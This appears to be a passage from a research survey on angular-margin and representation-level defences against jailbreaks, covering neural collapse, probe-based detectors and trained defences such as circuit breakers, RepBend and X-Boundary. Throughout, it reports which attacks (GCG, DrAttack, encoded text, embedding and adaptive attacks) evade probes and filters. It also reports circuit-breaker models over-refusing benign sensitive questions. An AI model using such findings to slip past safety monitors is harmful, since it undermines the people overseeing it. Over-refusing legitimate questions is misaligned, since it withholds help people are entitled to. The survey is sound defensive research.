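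Their evidence is that the input margin correlates with the distance between the representations of an image and its nearest adversarial version, and that this distance correlates with the score gap. The hypothesis predicts both correlations, but they don't prove it. The factor also has to be about the same for all the images. A loss that stretched the space around some harmful prompts more than around others would break the agreement, and nothing in an angular margin loss prevents that.

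### Neural collapse

Long training can also remove the differences between inputs that make it possible to rank them. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when training continues well after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. The representations of each class shrink towards their average. The class averages become equally distant from their common centre and spread out as widely as possible, in the simplex arrangement that Zhou and colleagues proved optimal for normalised margin losses. The classifier's weight vectors line up with these averages, and it ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest average.

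Ordinary training can therefore produce, on its training data, the geometry that angular margin losses aim for. If collapse were complete, every example in a class would have the same feature margin, so the margin would be useless for finding fragile inputs. In the steep toy network from earlier, which has its boundary at 0.99 and clips its angles, harmful inputs of 1 and 3 are both exactly 90 degrees from the boundary, although their input margins are 0.01 and 2.01.

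Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks never collapse completely. They think the small remaining distance between a representation and its class average carries the information about the input margin. If so, a loss that keeps compressing its classes would gradually remove the information that a filter needs.

### What attacks do to a collapsed network

The researchers who first described neural collapse suggested that it helps against adversarial inputs. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two kinds of image network for 400 passes through the data, long enough for the features of the training images to collapse, and then attacked those images with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255.

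Random noise of similar size barely affected the geometry. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, and the altered images no longer formed clusters when grouped by their true class. Much of the structure returned when they were grouped by the class the network predicted. The attack had moved the representations from their own class to a position close to another class's average, with only a small difference in angle. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping.

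They also ran a targeted version, in which each image had to be classified as the next class in a fixed list. It succeeded every time. The averages of the altered images again pointed in directions as far apart as possible, close to those of their target classes, but the averages varied in length and the images were more scattered around them.

With ten classes the averages are 96.4 degrees apart, so these attacks turned the representations through most of that angle, well past the boundary. A filter that flags inputs near the boundary would have trouble with such images, because their angles are fairly typical of the wrong class. This happened even though the attack was designed only to make the network wrong about the true class.

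This is strong evidence against relying on separation alone, because the classes were compact and almost ideally spaced. These networks were trained without an angular margin loss, but one would have pushed them toward much the same arrangement. The measurements cover training images because collapse is much weaker on new images.

### Collapse in robust networks

Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial training until the networks classified every training image correctly, altered or not. The unaltered images collapsed as before. The altered images formed a second arrangement with the same class averages, but individual images were more spread out. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average was then enough to resist the attacks.

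On unaltered inputs, both kinds of network have similarly compact, widely spaced classes. An evaluation based on the gap between a language model's harmful and benign clusters would need to include attacked prompts to detect a difference that appears only under attack.

Collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. Training with TRADES also brought the loss towards zero, but by Su and colleagues' measure the resulting networks were roughly ten times as far from collapse. The collapse in the adversarially trained networks did not extend to attacked test images, on which accuracy was below 40%. *CÆNL* (2026), which trains networks with a loss that controls their representations, concludes from this work that robustness has to be tested separately from compactness. Other researchers still hope to get robustness from the geometry. *3D-ANC* (2025) spreads class centres evenly to protect networks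 that recognise three-dimensional shapes.

Su and colleagues found a more encouraging result in ordinary networks. They built simple classifiers from the class averages at earlier layers, and some of these correctly classified about 40% of images altered by an attack, when the full network got none right. But the attack targeted the network's final output, so an attacker who knew about the early-layer classifier could probably fool it much more often.

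### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

An attack can leap to another cluster only if the network stretches small changes enough. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use this to turn the score gap into a detector with a guarantee. If L is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network, any successful attack satisfies

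score gap after the attack ≤ √2 × L × (size of the change) − score gap before it.

With L = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the right-hand side is at most 0.71. A detector that rejects every input with a gap of 0.71 or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, including attacks designed to evade it. For an ordinary network, the known bounds on L are so large that the same rule would reject almost every input.

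Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating how quickly the network's output changes near each input. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected all the successful attacks in their tests, and the guarantee covered between 62% and 82% of those attacks. Confirming that the guarantee covers a particular attack requires the original image, which a deployed detector wouldn't have.

With a budget of 0.5, one of the detectors falsely rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. After adversarial training of the classifier, that rate fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. So the feature margin became much more useful once adversarial training had made the network less sensitive. A filter for prompts would face the same trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms, but without the guarantee, since a jailbreak doesn't have to stay within any distance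 of an original prompt.

### Margins as predictors of ordinary accuracy

Researchers have also studied whether margins predict how well a network does on new data that no attacker has altered. That work ranks whole networks, whereas margin consistency ranks inputs, so success at one task isn't evidence of success at the other.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, used a public collection of 550 trained image classifiers, divided into eight groups. They ranked the networks by their average margin over up to 5,000 training images and compared this ranking with test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the eight groups.

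| Margin | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Input margin | 0.24 |
| Feature margin, averaged over all layers | 0.42 |
| Feature margin, first layer | 0.51 |
| Constrained input margin | 0.66 |

The ordinary input margin, estimated here from the network's slope, was a poor predictor. In two of the groups, networks with larger input margins tended to be slightly less accurate. The constrained margin was a much better predictor. It measures the distance to the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, even if the boundary is closer in other directions.

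An attacker can use those other directions. Mouton and colleagues suggest that networks are vulnerable partly because decision boundaries lie close to inputs in directions where natural images vary only moderately. The margin that best predicted ordinary accuracy therefore leaves out many of the changes an attack could use. Similarly, a gap between harmful and benign prompts could predict performance well on ordinary prompts but poorly under attack.

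Margins are only loosely related even to ordinary accuracy. Mouton and colleagues note that when Elsayed and colleagues trained networks to have larger margins, the margins grew but test accuracy didn't improve significantly. Mouton (2024) found in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that in many cases large margins did not correlate strongly with the error rate on new data.

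### Later uses and text models

*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies margin consistency to microscope images of lung cancer, and repeats the warning that input margins mean little in networks without adversarial training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a 2025 method that saves computation during training by using the score gap to choose which images to attack.

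Recent theory closely resembles the certificate for Lipschitz networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves the step that links a flipped decision to a change in the scores, which doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses a local Lipschitz constant instead of one for the whole network.

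Tests of margin consistency on text models are hard to find. The closest result is a lemma in *FragileFlow* (2026), which studies the robustness of foundation models. Much like the certificate, the lemma guarantees that the model's choice stays the same if the correct answer leads by more than twice the largest change in any answer's score. It does not bound how far a rewording can move the scores.

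Measuring Kendall's tau for prompts would also require a substitute for the input margin. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring the computation an attack needs, which might work here. One could rank harmful requests by how much computation an attack needs to succeed on each, and see whether those with the largest feature margins need the most. The ranking would depend on the attack, so the test would be worth repeating with several attacks.

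## What jailbreaks do to the separation inside language models

Chat models already separate harmful requests from benign ones to some extent, even without a loss that trains them to. It helps to know how much of this separation survives a jailbreak before asking whether an angular margin could widen it. Studies of very similar models have reached different conclusions about how much survives.

### Measuring the separation

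Researchers usually measure the separation between harmful and benign prompts with a linear probe, a linear classifier they train on a model's representations while leaving the model unchanged. They run both kinds of prompt through the model and save each prompt's vector at one layer and token position. They fit the probe to some of these vectors and test it on the rest, then repeat this for other layers.

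Testing on held-out prompts is essential because a flat boundary can almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even with random labels, when there are fewer prompts than entries in each vector. In Llama 3 8B, each vector has 4,096 entries.

Results on held-out prompts from the same collection can still mislead, because those prompts share any quirks of the training prompts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, detecting malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Probes for this task had reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly position within it, scored 0.91 to 0.98 on their own. The paper recommends training on matched benign examples, such as the same moment in the same task without the injected text, or harmless text with the attack's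 formatting.

### Disguised harmful and benign prompts

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how jailbreaks affect the separation between harmful and harmless queries. They took harmful queries from AdvBench, a standard collection, and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless query with similar wording. They then applied the same two jailbreak methods to both sets. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, probes at the last token of the prompt separated harmful from harmless queries almost perfectly before the jailbreaks were applied. With the jailbreaks, accuracy fell to about 80%, and the error rate was about ten times as high.

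Guessing would get about 50%, so the representations still carried a good deal of information about harm. Zhang and colleagues also trained on only a tenth of their examples. AdvBench has 520 queries, so they trained each probe on roughly a hundred vectors at most, and more training data might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a much more favourable result in *SafeInt*. They trained classifiers to distinguish safe prompts, plain harmful prompts, and jailbreaks produced by an automated attack called GCG. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B Instruct. Accuracy stayed above 95% in all four from the tenth or eleventh layer on. When the test also included two attacks absent from training, accuracy was still above 90% in most layers of three models. In the fourth, Vicuna, it exceeded 90% mainly in the middle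 layers.

The safe prompts in that study were ordinary, undisguised instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so a classifier could do well by recognising the disguise alone. The 95% figure shows that disguised harmful prompts can be told apart from plain benign ones. The 80% figure measures how well probes can tell a disguised harmful prompt from a benign prompt with the same disguise, which is much closer to what a safety filter needs to do.

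The jailbreaks in Wu and colleagues' study were also distinguishable from plain harmful prompts. They had left the harmful cluster without joining the ordinary benign one. This resembles dodging in face recognition more than impersonation. Training with a margin loss on only plain harmful and plain benign prompts sets no target for these jailbreaks.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found a clear separation in eight models, starting in the early layers. They summarised each prompt's representations at a given layer as 20 numbers and trained a small classifier on them. Three of the models were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the separation can't depend on learned refusals. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play and similar instructions, and none were automatically optimised. Such prompts are a recognisable kind of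 text, so the classifiers may have detected that kind of text more than the harm.

### Signals that persist under attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined attention heads, the units within each layer that gather information from other parts of the prompt. They kept only harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when rewritten as a jailbreak. Out of about 10,000 attack samples, this left 378 pairs of plain and jailbroken requests for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B.

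They started from a "refusal direction", the difference between the average representations of harmful and benign prompts. For each attention head, they measured how strongly its output at the end of the instruction contributed to this direction. The table shows how jailbreaks affected the heads that had clearly distinguished plain harmful prompts from benign ones.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
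| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Little changed under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Weaker under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Stronger under attack | 17 | 19 |

The weakened heads were mostly in the first four layers, and the strengthened ones mostly in layers 5 to 12. Yin and colleagues conclude that successful attacks bypass the model's representation of harm without erasing it.

The remaining signal is weaker, though. The average strength of the heads' activity in the middle layers was 28% lower under attack in Llama 3 and 44% lower in Llama 2. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that probes made more errors but still did much better than guessing.

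Some of the persistent signal may not be about harm. When Yin and colleagues traced the activity back to individual words, the strengthened heads responded mainly to the attack's added text and hardly at all to the harmful request inside it. Their benign prompts were again plain Alpaca instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a benign prompt with the same added text would have had the same effect.

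Their detector gives some evidence that the signal reflects more than whether a prompt is disguised, but how useful this persistent signal is depends on the model. The detector adds up the most informative activations and needs no training. On WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes benign prompts resembling attacks, it achieved an F1 score, averaged over the harmful and benign classes, of 0.943 with Llama 3. With Llama 2 it scored 0.880, slightly worse than the 0.885 from treating the model's own refusals as detections.

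### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Benign prompts | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmless rewrites with the same disguise | Two methods | Accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| Wu and colleagues | Plain instructions | GCG, plus two unseen methods | Above 95% on GCG; mostly above 90% with unseen methods |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Labelled benign prompts | Mostly role-play | Clear separation from early layers |
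| Yin and colleagues | Plain instructions | Several methods, successes only | Signal persists but is weaker |

Differences in layer or token position probably don't explain the gap between the first two rows, because both studies tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, read the last token of the prompt, and fitted classifiers at every layer. The studies used different attacks, which may explain part of the gap. Differences in the benign prompts seem the most likely cause, but neither study changed only the benign prompts, so this is an inference.

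Token position can still matter. *HARC* (2026) distinguishes a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Earlier researchers had measured harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal after the markers that close the user's turn. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions differ most in the late layers. A jailbreak could therefore weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place. A probe at the end of the prompt may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse, and that signal should be weak in a study that selects successful jailbreaks.

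The separation also changes while the model is answering. Zhang and colleagues trained probes at each position in harmful and benign answers. In the original models, the two became harder to separate as the harmful answer continued, even as its harmful content became explicit. *HARC* starts from a more hopeful hypothesis, that the model may still recognize harm during the answer even after a jailbreak has bypassed refusal.

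### The choice of benign prompts

*What Intermediate Layers Know* tests the effect of the benign prompts more directly, by changing them while keeping the harmful ones fixed. Its uncertainty score, read here from a middle layer, is the share of steps through the prompt at which the model's uncertainty about the next token moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. The table gives the average AUROC over three collections of harmful prompts.

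| Model | Against routine benign prompts | Against benign prompts on sensitive themes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the benign prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. In the worst case, with Llama on the StrongREJECT collection, a harmful prompt scored higher than a sensitive benign one only 9% of the time. Some of the benign prompts are debatable, but others are plainly legitimate, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste. The researchers conclude that their score reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful.

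This result is limited evidence about jailbreaks because the score isn't a linear probe and the researchers didn't check whether the harmful prompts would get a harmful answer.

Linear probes have a milder version of the same problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. The same probes, trained on a base model, kept a similar AUROC on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from it, even though the harmfulness direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The separation was therefore less sensitive to this rotation than to a change in the benign prompts.

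A probe with a high AUROC can also have a badly placed threshold. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.933 and a threshold set to block 1% of general instructions. The probe blocked 26% of the benign prompts in a safety benchmark at that threshold, so someone who tested it only on general instructions would have greatly underestimated its false alarms.

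Broader changes to the data can be even worse. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. In the worst case, the probes put nearly every prompt in the wrong class. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of the meaning of the request.

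An angular margin loss would start from the same kind of labelled examples. If the benign examples are all routine requests, the loss can be very low even when the model has only separated sensitive topics from everyday ones, which puts harmless questions about medicine or crime on the harmful side. Widening the margin would then push those questions further from the other benign prompts. Including sensitive and disguised benign prompts in training would make separating prompts by topic less effective at lowering the loss.

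### Detectors that rely on the gap

Probes add little computation as safety filters because they reuse representations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate safety model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, probes were about as robust as classifiers made by fine-tuning a whole language model. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, so useful information seems to be spread through the network.

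Other detectors use a separate sentence encoder, a small network that turns a whole prompt into one vector. They also have to place a boundary between clusters, though they don't measure the gap inside the chat model. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on vectors from a fixed encoder. The encoder scales every vector to length 1, so the classifiers use only direction, as an angular margin loss does. In the main test, the best classifier caught 95.9% of harmful prompts, but its results varied much more across particular attack families.

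| Attack family | Prompts | Detected at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 60 | 100% |
| Encoded text, decoded first | 100 | 100% |
| Encoded text, not decoded | 100 | 7% |
| DrAttack | 60 | 0% |

The classifier gives each prompt a harm score between 0 and 1 and blocks it at 0.25 or above. DrAttack prompts scored 0.05 on average. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 blocks all of them and none of 2,000 benign prompts.

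That fix is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures. Most of the reported DrAttack scores are between 0.019 and 0.023, which is still below the new threshold of 0.03. The precision in the main test also implies that about 5% of benign prompts scored above 0.25, so the new threshold should produce at least that many false alarms. Even if the fix works, it relies on choosing the threshold after seeing the attack, which isn't possible for a deployed filter facing a new attack.

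Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, came closer to angular margin training because they also trained the encoder. Their loss makes the cosine between two prompts with the same label higher than the cosine between a harmful and a benign prompt. They then cluster the harmful and benign vectors separately, and classify each new prompt by the cluster centre closest to it in angle.

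On new examples from the same datasets, training the encoder raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points, to between about 80% and 95%. When Qiu and Li applied each detector to the other datasets, accuracy averaged 71.9% over 12 combinations. The two best combinations shared some prompts between their training and test data, and excluding those two combinations lowers the average to 68.0%. Calling every prompt harmful would score 52% to 63%, depending on the dataset. Most of the advantage from the wider gap therefore disappeared on unfamiliar data, even though nobody had searched for prompts to defeat these detectors.

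Sensitive vocabulary was a problem here too. In a test on whole conversations, the detector flagged none of the 168 completely benign ones, but 45% of another 160 that had benign goals and contained harmful or toxic words.

Qiu and Li also tried splitting the harmful prompts into tighter subgroups. They tracked the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. On one dataset, the score among the harmful subgroups rose from 0.22 to 0.89, while the score between harmful and benign prompts fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The accuracy of nearest-centre detection fell from 94.1% to 91.2%. An ordinary linear classifier on the same vectors lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, even though the harmful-benign score had almost halved.

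In *Feature Averaging*, more detailed labels made small image classifiers more robust, but Qiu and Li's subgroups brought no such benefit. An important difference is that Qiu and Li found their subgroups with an algorithm rather than by labelling kinds of harm. They also measured accuracy on fixed test sets, not robustness to a new search for attacks.

White-box attackers have defeated activation monitors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

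## Language models trained to separate harmful activations

Probes and filters rely on whatever separation a model already has between its activations on harmful and harmless text. Several research groups have instead fine-tuned the model to change its activations on harmful text, but none of them used an angular margin loss. Two searches of a large preprint archive in December 2026 found no study that trains a language model's activations with ArcFace or AM-Softmax for safety. The searches didn't cover the rest of the web, so such a study may exist.

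Two papers come close to training a language model with an angular margin objective to separate harmful activations. *Scalable Framework for Classifying AI-Generated Content Across Modalities* (2025) discusses ArcFace, an angular margin loss, but for recognising AI-generated content. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) defines a "Safety Alignment Margin" using cosine distances between the scores a model gives to possible first words of its answer. The margin is large when answers of one kind, such as refusals, resemble each other more than they resemble other kinds. But the paper uses it to evaluate a trained model, not as part of the training loss.

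The closest evidence comes from contrastive losses, which pull some vectors together and push others apart. Some measure angles and some have margins, but they don't all compare the same things.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from the idea that jailbreaks vary endlessly but the harmful answers they produce have much in common. They therefore train on harmful answers, often with the request removed, and use no jailbreaks. They run each text through the model in training and through a frozen copy of the original, and compare the two vectors at chosen layers. The loss has two terms:

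- **Rerouting**, for harmful text, is max(0, cos θ), where θ is the angle between the old vector and the new one.
- **Retaining**, for ordinary conversations and refusals, is the Euclidean distance between the old vector and the new one.

Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses. The rerouting loss is 1 if the harmful vector hasn't turned, 0.5 if it has turned 60 degrees, and 0 if it has turned 90 degrees or more.

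Simko and colleagues show that the rerouting term is an old kind of contrastive loss. If the distance between two vectors is 1 − cos θ, the term equals max(0, 1 − distance), which penalises any distance below a margin of 1. So circuit breakers have an angular margin, but it lies between the new and old vectors of the same harmful text. Neither term in the circuit-breaker loss compares harmful text with benign text.

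Suppose the vectors for harmful text start at 0 degrees in a plane and those for benign text at 90. Training could bring the loss to zero by turning the harmful vectors 90 degrees, which would leave both groups pointing the same way. This exact outcome is unlikely in real representations, which have thousands of dimensions and so many other perpendicular directions, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

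The method can work without a gap between harmful and benign activations because it disrupts the model as it writes the answer. Later layers depend on the original activations to continue a harmful text, and without them the model tends to produce nonsense or a refusal. Zou and colleagues contrast this with classifying prompts as attacks or non-attacks.

In their tests on Llama 3 8B, the average success rate across nine attacks and undisguised requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. On Mistral 7B it fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. An adversarially trained version of Mistral averaged 31.7%. The attack used in its training succeeded 7.8% of the time, but another succeeded 68.7% of the time. Adversarial training has been the most dependable defence for image classifiers, where every attack must keep its pixel changes within the same limit, but training a language model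 against one kind of jailbreak may give little protection against a very different kind.

Zou and colleagues also examined the Llama model's internal vectors as it processed the start of a harmful answer. The vectors turned sharply starting at layer 10, the first of the two layers the researchers had trained. They often became much longer too, although the rerouting term ignores length.

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues left the model unchanged and used a probe to stop it whenever an answer looked harmful. They set the probe's threshold so that it refused about as many ordinary requests as circuit breakers did.

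| Average attack success | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.1% | 11.2% |

Probing the existing activations therefore gave most of the benefit of training the model to change them. The comparison favors the probes, though, because the attacker didn't know about them and never tried to evade them.

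### RepBend

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the angle in the rerouting term with a distance. Their method, RepBend, minimises

½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β × (average cosine) + γ × KL.

Here v_s is the difference between the new and old vectors for a safe text, and v_u is the same difference for an unsafe one. Using Euclidean distance, the first term keeps safe text where it was and the second pushes unsafe text away from its old position. The third term uses the average cosine between pairs of vectors for unsafe requests to make them point in similar directions, which encourages a uniform refusal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's word probabilities on safe text have drifted from the original's. The numbers α, β and γ set the strength of the terms.

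The only angular term makes harmful vectors resemble one another, and again no term separates them from benign ones. The loss also has no margin, so the model can keep lowering it by moving unsafe text further away. Simko and colleagues note that someone must decide when to stop, and Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that results can be sensitive to the strengths of the terms.

Yousefpour and colleagues compared activations for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and found that the distance between the two groups grew after training, especially in the later layers. Because they measured Euclidean distance, longer vectors could explain some or all of the increase. In their own tests on Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of eight attacks fell from 34.0% to 3.1%.

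### The triplet defence

Simko and colleagues added the missing comparison. Let h be a text's vector in the original model and h′ its vector in the model being trained, and let c be the average of the new harmful vectors in the current batch. With d as the distance, their two main terms are

- **benign**: max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, c) + 500)
- **harmful**: max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + 1500).

The benign term is zero once a benign vector is at least 500 units closer to its old position than to the harmful centre, and the harmful term is zero once a harmful vector is at least 1,500 units closer to that centre than to its old position. A third term, the same KL divergence as in RepBend, helps preserve the model's behaviour on benign text.

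The paper's appendix defines the distance as a balanced mixture of Euclidean distance and cosine distance, 1 − cos θ. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so practically all of a 500-unit or 1,500-unit margin has to come from the Euclidean part. The triplet defence therefore has no meaningful angular margin, even though its distance depends partly on angle.

The model could even satisfy both terms without changing any angle. Suppose every harmful vector is (3, 4) and every benign one is (5, 0), 53 degrees apart. Training multiplies the harmful vectors by 1,001, to (3003, 4004), and leaves the benign ones alone. The harmful vectors are now 5,000 units from their old position and sit on their own centre, and the benign vectors are about 5,000 units from that centre. Both terms are zero, but the two groups are still 53 degrees apart. The ArcFace loss would not improve, because it ignores vector length.

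Simko and colleagues don't report the angle between harmful and benign vectors after training, so it isn't clear how much of the separation is angular. They included Euclidean distance because they consider a vector's length important too.

In the full version, Simko and colleagues also generate harder harmful examples, because Llama 3 already refuses most plain harmful requests and its activations on them may differ from those during a successful jailbreak. They insert a small extra component at a random layer and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. They use the resulting vectors for 30% of the harmful examples and keep retraining the component as the model changes. This is a form of adversarial training that alters activations inside the model, so it can produce vectors that no prompt would.

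### Results on Llama 3 8B

The table gives results for embedding attacks, which add freely chosen vectors to the prompt. Simko and colleagues tried six settings of the attack on each of 41 harmful behaviours and kept the most harmful result. The number of behaviours is in brackets.

| Model | Success, StrongREJECT judge | Success, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.24% (37) | 100% (41) |
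| Circuit breakers | 29.27% (12) | 90.24% (37) |
| RepBend | 39.02% (16) | 73.17% (30) |
| Triplet | 12.20% (5) | 65.85% (27) |
| Triplet with adversarial examples | 4.88% (2) | 75.61% (31) |

Both judges are fine-tuned language models. The HarmBench judge gives a yes or no, and the StrongREJECT judge gives a score from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 counts as a success here. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge relies too much on the opening words of an answer. With these defences, a model often begins a compliant answer and then collapses into nonsense, and the HarmBench judge tends to classify such answers as harmful.

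The StrongREJECT figures are probably the better measure of how often the attack produces usable instructions. The HarmBench figures still suggest that it got the best-defended models to start complying with most requests. The attack searches only for a compliant opening, so one that searched for a coherent harmful answer might succeed more often. Pang and colleagues' image defence also looked much stronger when the attack had the wrong objective.

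With adversarial examples, the successes fell from five behaviours to two by the StrongREJECT judge, but the samples are small and chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 4% to 26% for the first result and about 1% to 17% for the second. The gap between RepBend's 16 and the triplet defence's five is harder to attribute to chance.

Attacks that search over text succeeded less often. According to the HarmBench judge, the stronger of two such attacks succeeded on 52.5% of 80 behaviours against the original model, 13.75% against circuit breakers and 11.25% against RepBend. It never succeeded against the plain triplet model, but succeeded on three behaviours (3.75%) against the version with adversarial examples. An attack with a true success rate of 3.7% would still fail on all 80 behaviours about one time in 20.

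The paper's introduction reports a fall from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for this text attack. No single model achieved both results, which come from two different versions of the defence, scored by two different judges.

On Mistral 7B, by the StrongREJECT judge, the embedding attack succeeded on 34.15% of behaviours against the triplet defence and 41.46% against circuit breakers, a difference of three behaviours. By the HarmBench judge, the triplet defence did worse, with the attack succeeding on 97.56% of behaviours, compared with 85.37% for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for Llama, which may explain some of the triplet defence's weakness. A margin suited to one model may not suit another, as one would expect of a margin in Euclidean units.

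### What each part of the loss adds

Simko and colleagues trained four versions of their defence, each with one more part than the last. These are the results under embedding attacks.

| Version | StrongREJECT judge | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Moves harmful vectors from their old positions | 21.95% (9) | 92.68% (38) |
| Also clusters harmful vectors | 7.32% (3) | 78.05% (32) |
| Also separates benign vectors from harmful ones | 12.20% (5) | 65.85% (27) |
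| Also uses adversarial examples | 4.88% (2) | 75.61% (31) |

The part that clusters harmful vectors made the clearest difference, with both judges counting six fewer successful attacks. The part that separates benign from harmful vectors most resembles a two-class angular margin loss. Adding it increased the number of successful attacks according to one judge and reduced it according to the other, while a weaker text attack went from one success to none. Simko and colleagues conclude that this second part is important, but the attack results hardly support that.

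Fakorede and colleagues' image classifiers showed a similar pattern, gaining robustness from compact classes but almost none from spreading the classes apart.

The result for the adversarial examples also depends on the judge, with three fewer successes under StrongREJECT and four more under HarmBench. When Simko and colleagues averaged over the six attack settings instead of keeping the worst result, the success rate under StrongREJECT fell from 2.44% to 0.49%. This supports a benefit, but the rates are based on very few successes.

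None of these versions isolates the effect of the margin. The nearest comparison is between RepBend and the second version in the table, which moves and clusters harmful vectors in much the same way but has a margin. Success was 39.02% for RepBend and 7.32% for the version with a margin under the StrongREJECT judge, but 73.17% and 78.05% under the HarmBench judge. The two methods also differ in how they measure distance and in other training settings. The margin has an unusual role here, because RepBend pushes harmful vectors away without limit and adding a margin sets a point where the pushing stops. If the margin helped, it may have done so by preventing too much movement.

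### Turning refusals away from benign look-alikes

One method does set an explicit angle between harmful and benign text. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found that in models trained with circuit breakers, the vectors for some harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how methamphetamine harms the body, were mixed in with the harmful ones. The models then refused many such questions.

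X-Boundary keeps both circuit-breaker terms and adds a third, max(0, cos θ), where θ is the angle between a refusal's vector and the vector of a benign look-alike. The term is zero when the two vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. It uses refusals in place of harmful text because training moves most harmful vectors towards the refusals anyway.

Lu and colleagues tested three models on jailbreaks that span several turns of conversation. For a fair comparison, they retrained circuit breakers on the same kind of conversation. The table gives simple averages over three attacks and over four collections of benign prompts.

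| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original | 39.2% | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| Attack success, circuit breakers | 9.0% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Attack success, X-Boundary | 9.2% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Benign prompts refused, original | 9.4% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Benign prompts refused, circuit breakers | 34.8% | 31.1% | 45.6% |
| Benign prompts refused, X-Boundary | 14.8% | 11.9% | 19.8% |

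The angular term more than halved the share of benign prompts refused, but attack success stayed the same or rose slightly. The models improved greatly at distinguishing sensitive questions from harmful ones at a similar level of protection, but this isn't evidence that a wider angle makes jailbreaks harder to find. Together with the triplet ablation, the result suggests that separating harmful from benign vectors mainly reduces refusals of benign prompts, and that most of the protection comes from disrupting the harmful vectors themselves.

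X-Boundary still differs from an angular margin loss because it has no class directions and stops increasing the angle at 90 degrees, whereas ArcFace can push two classes 180 degrees apart.

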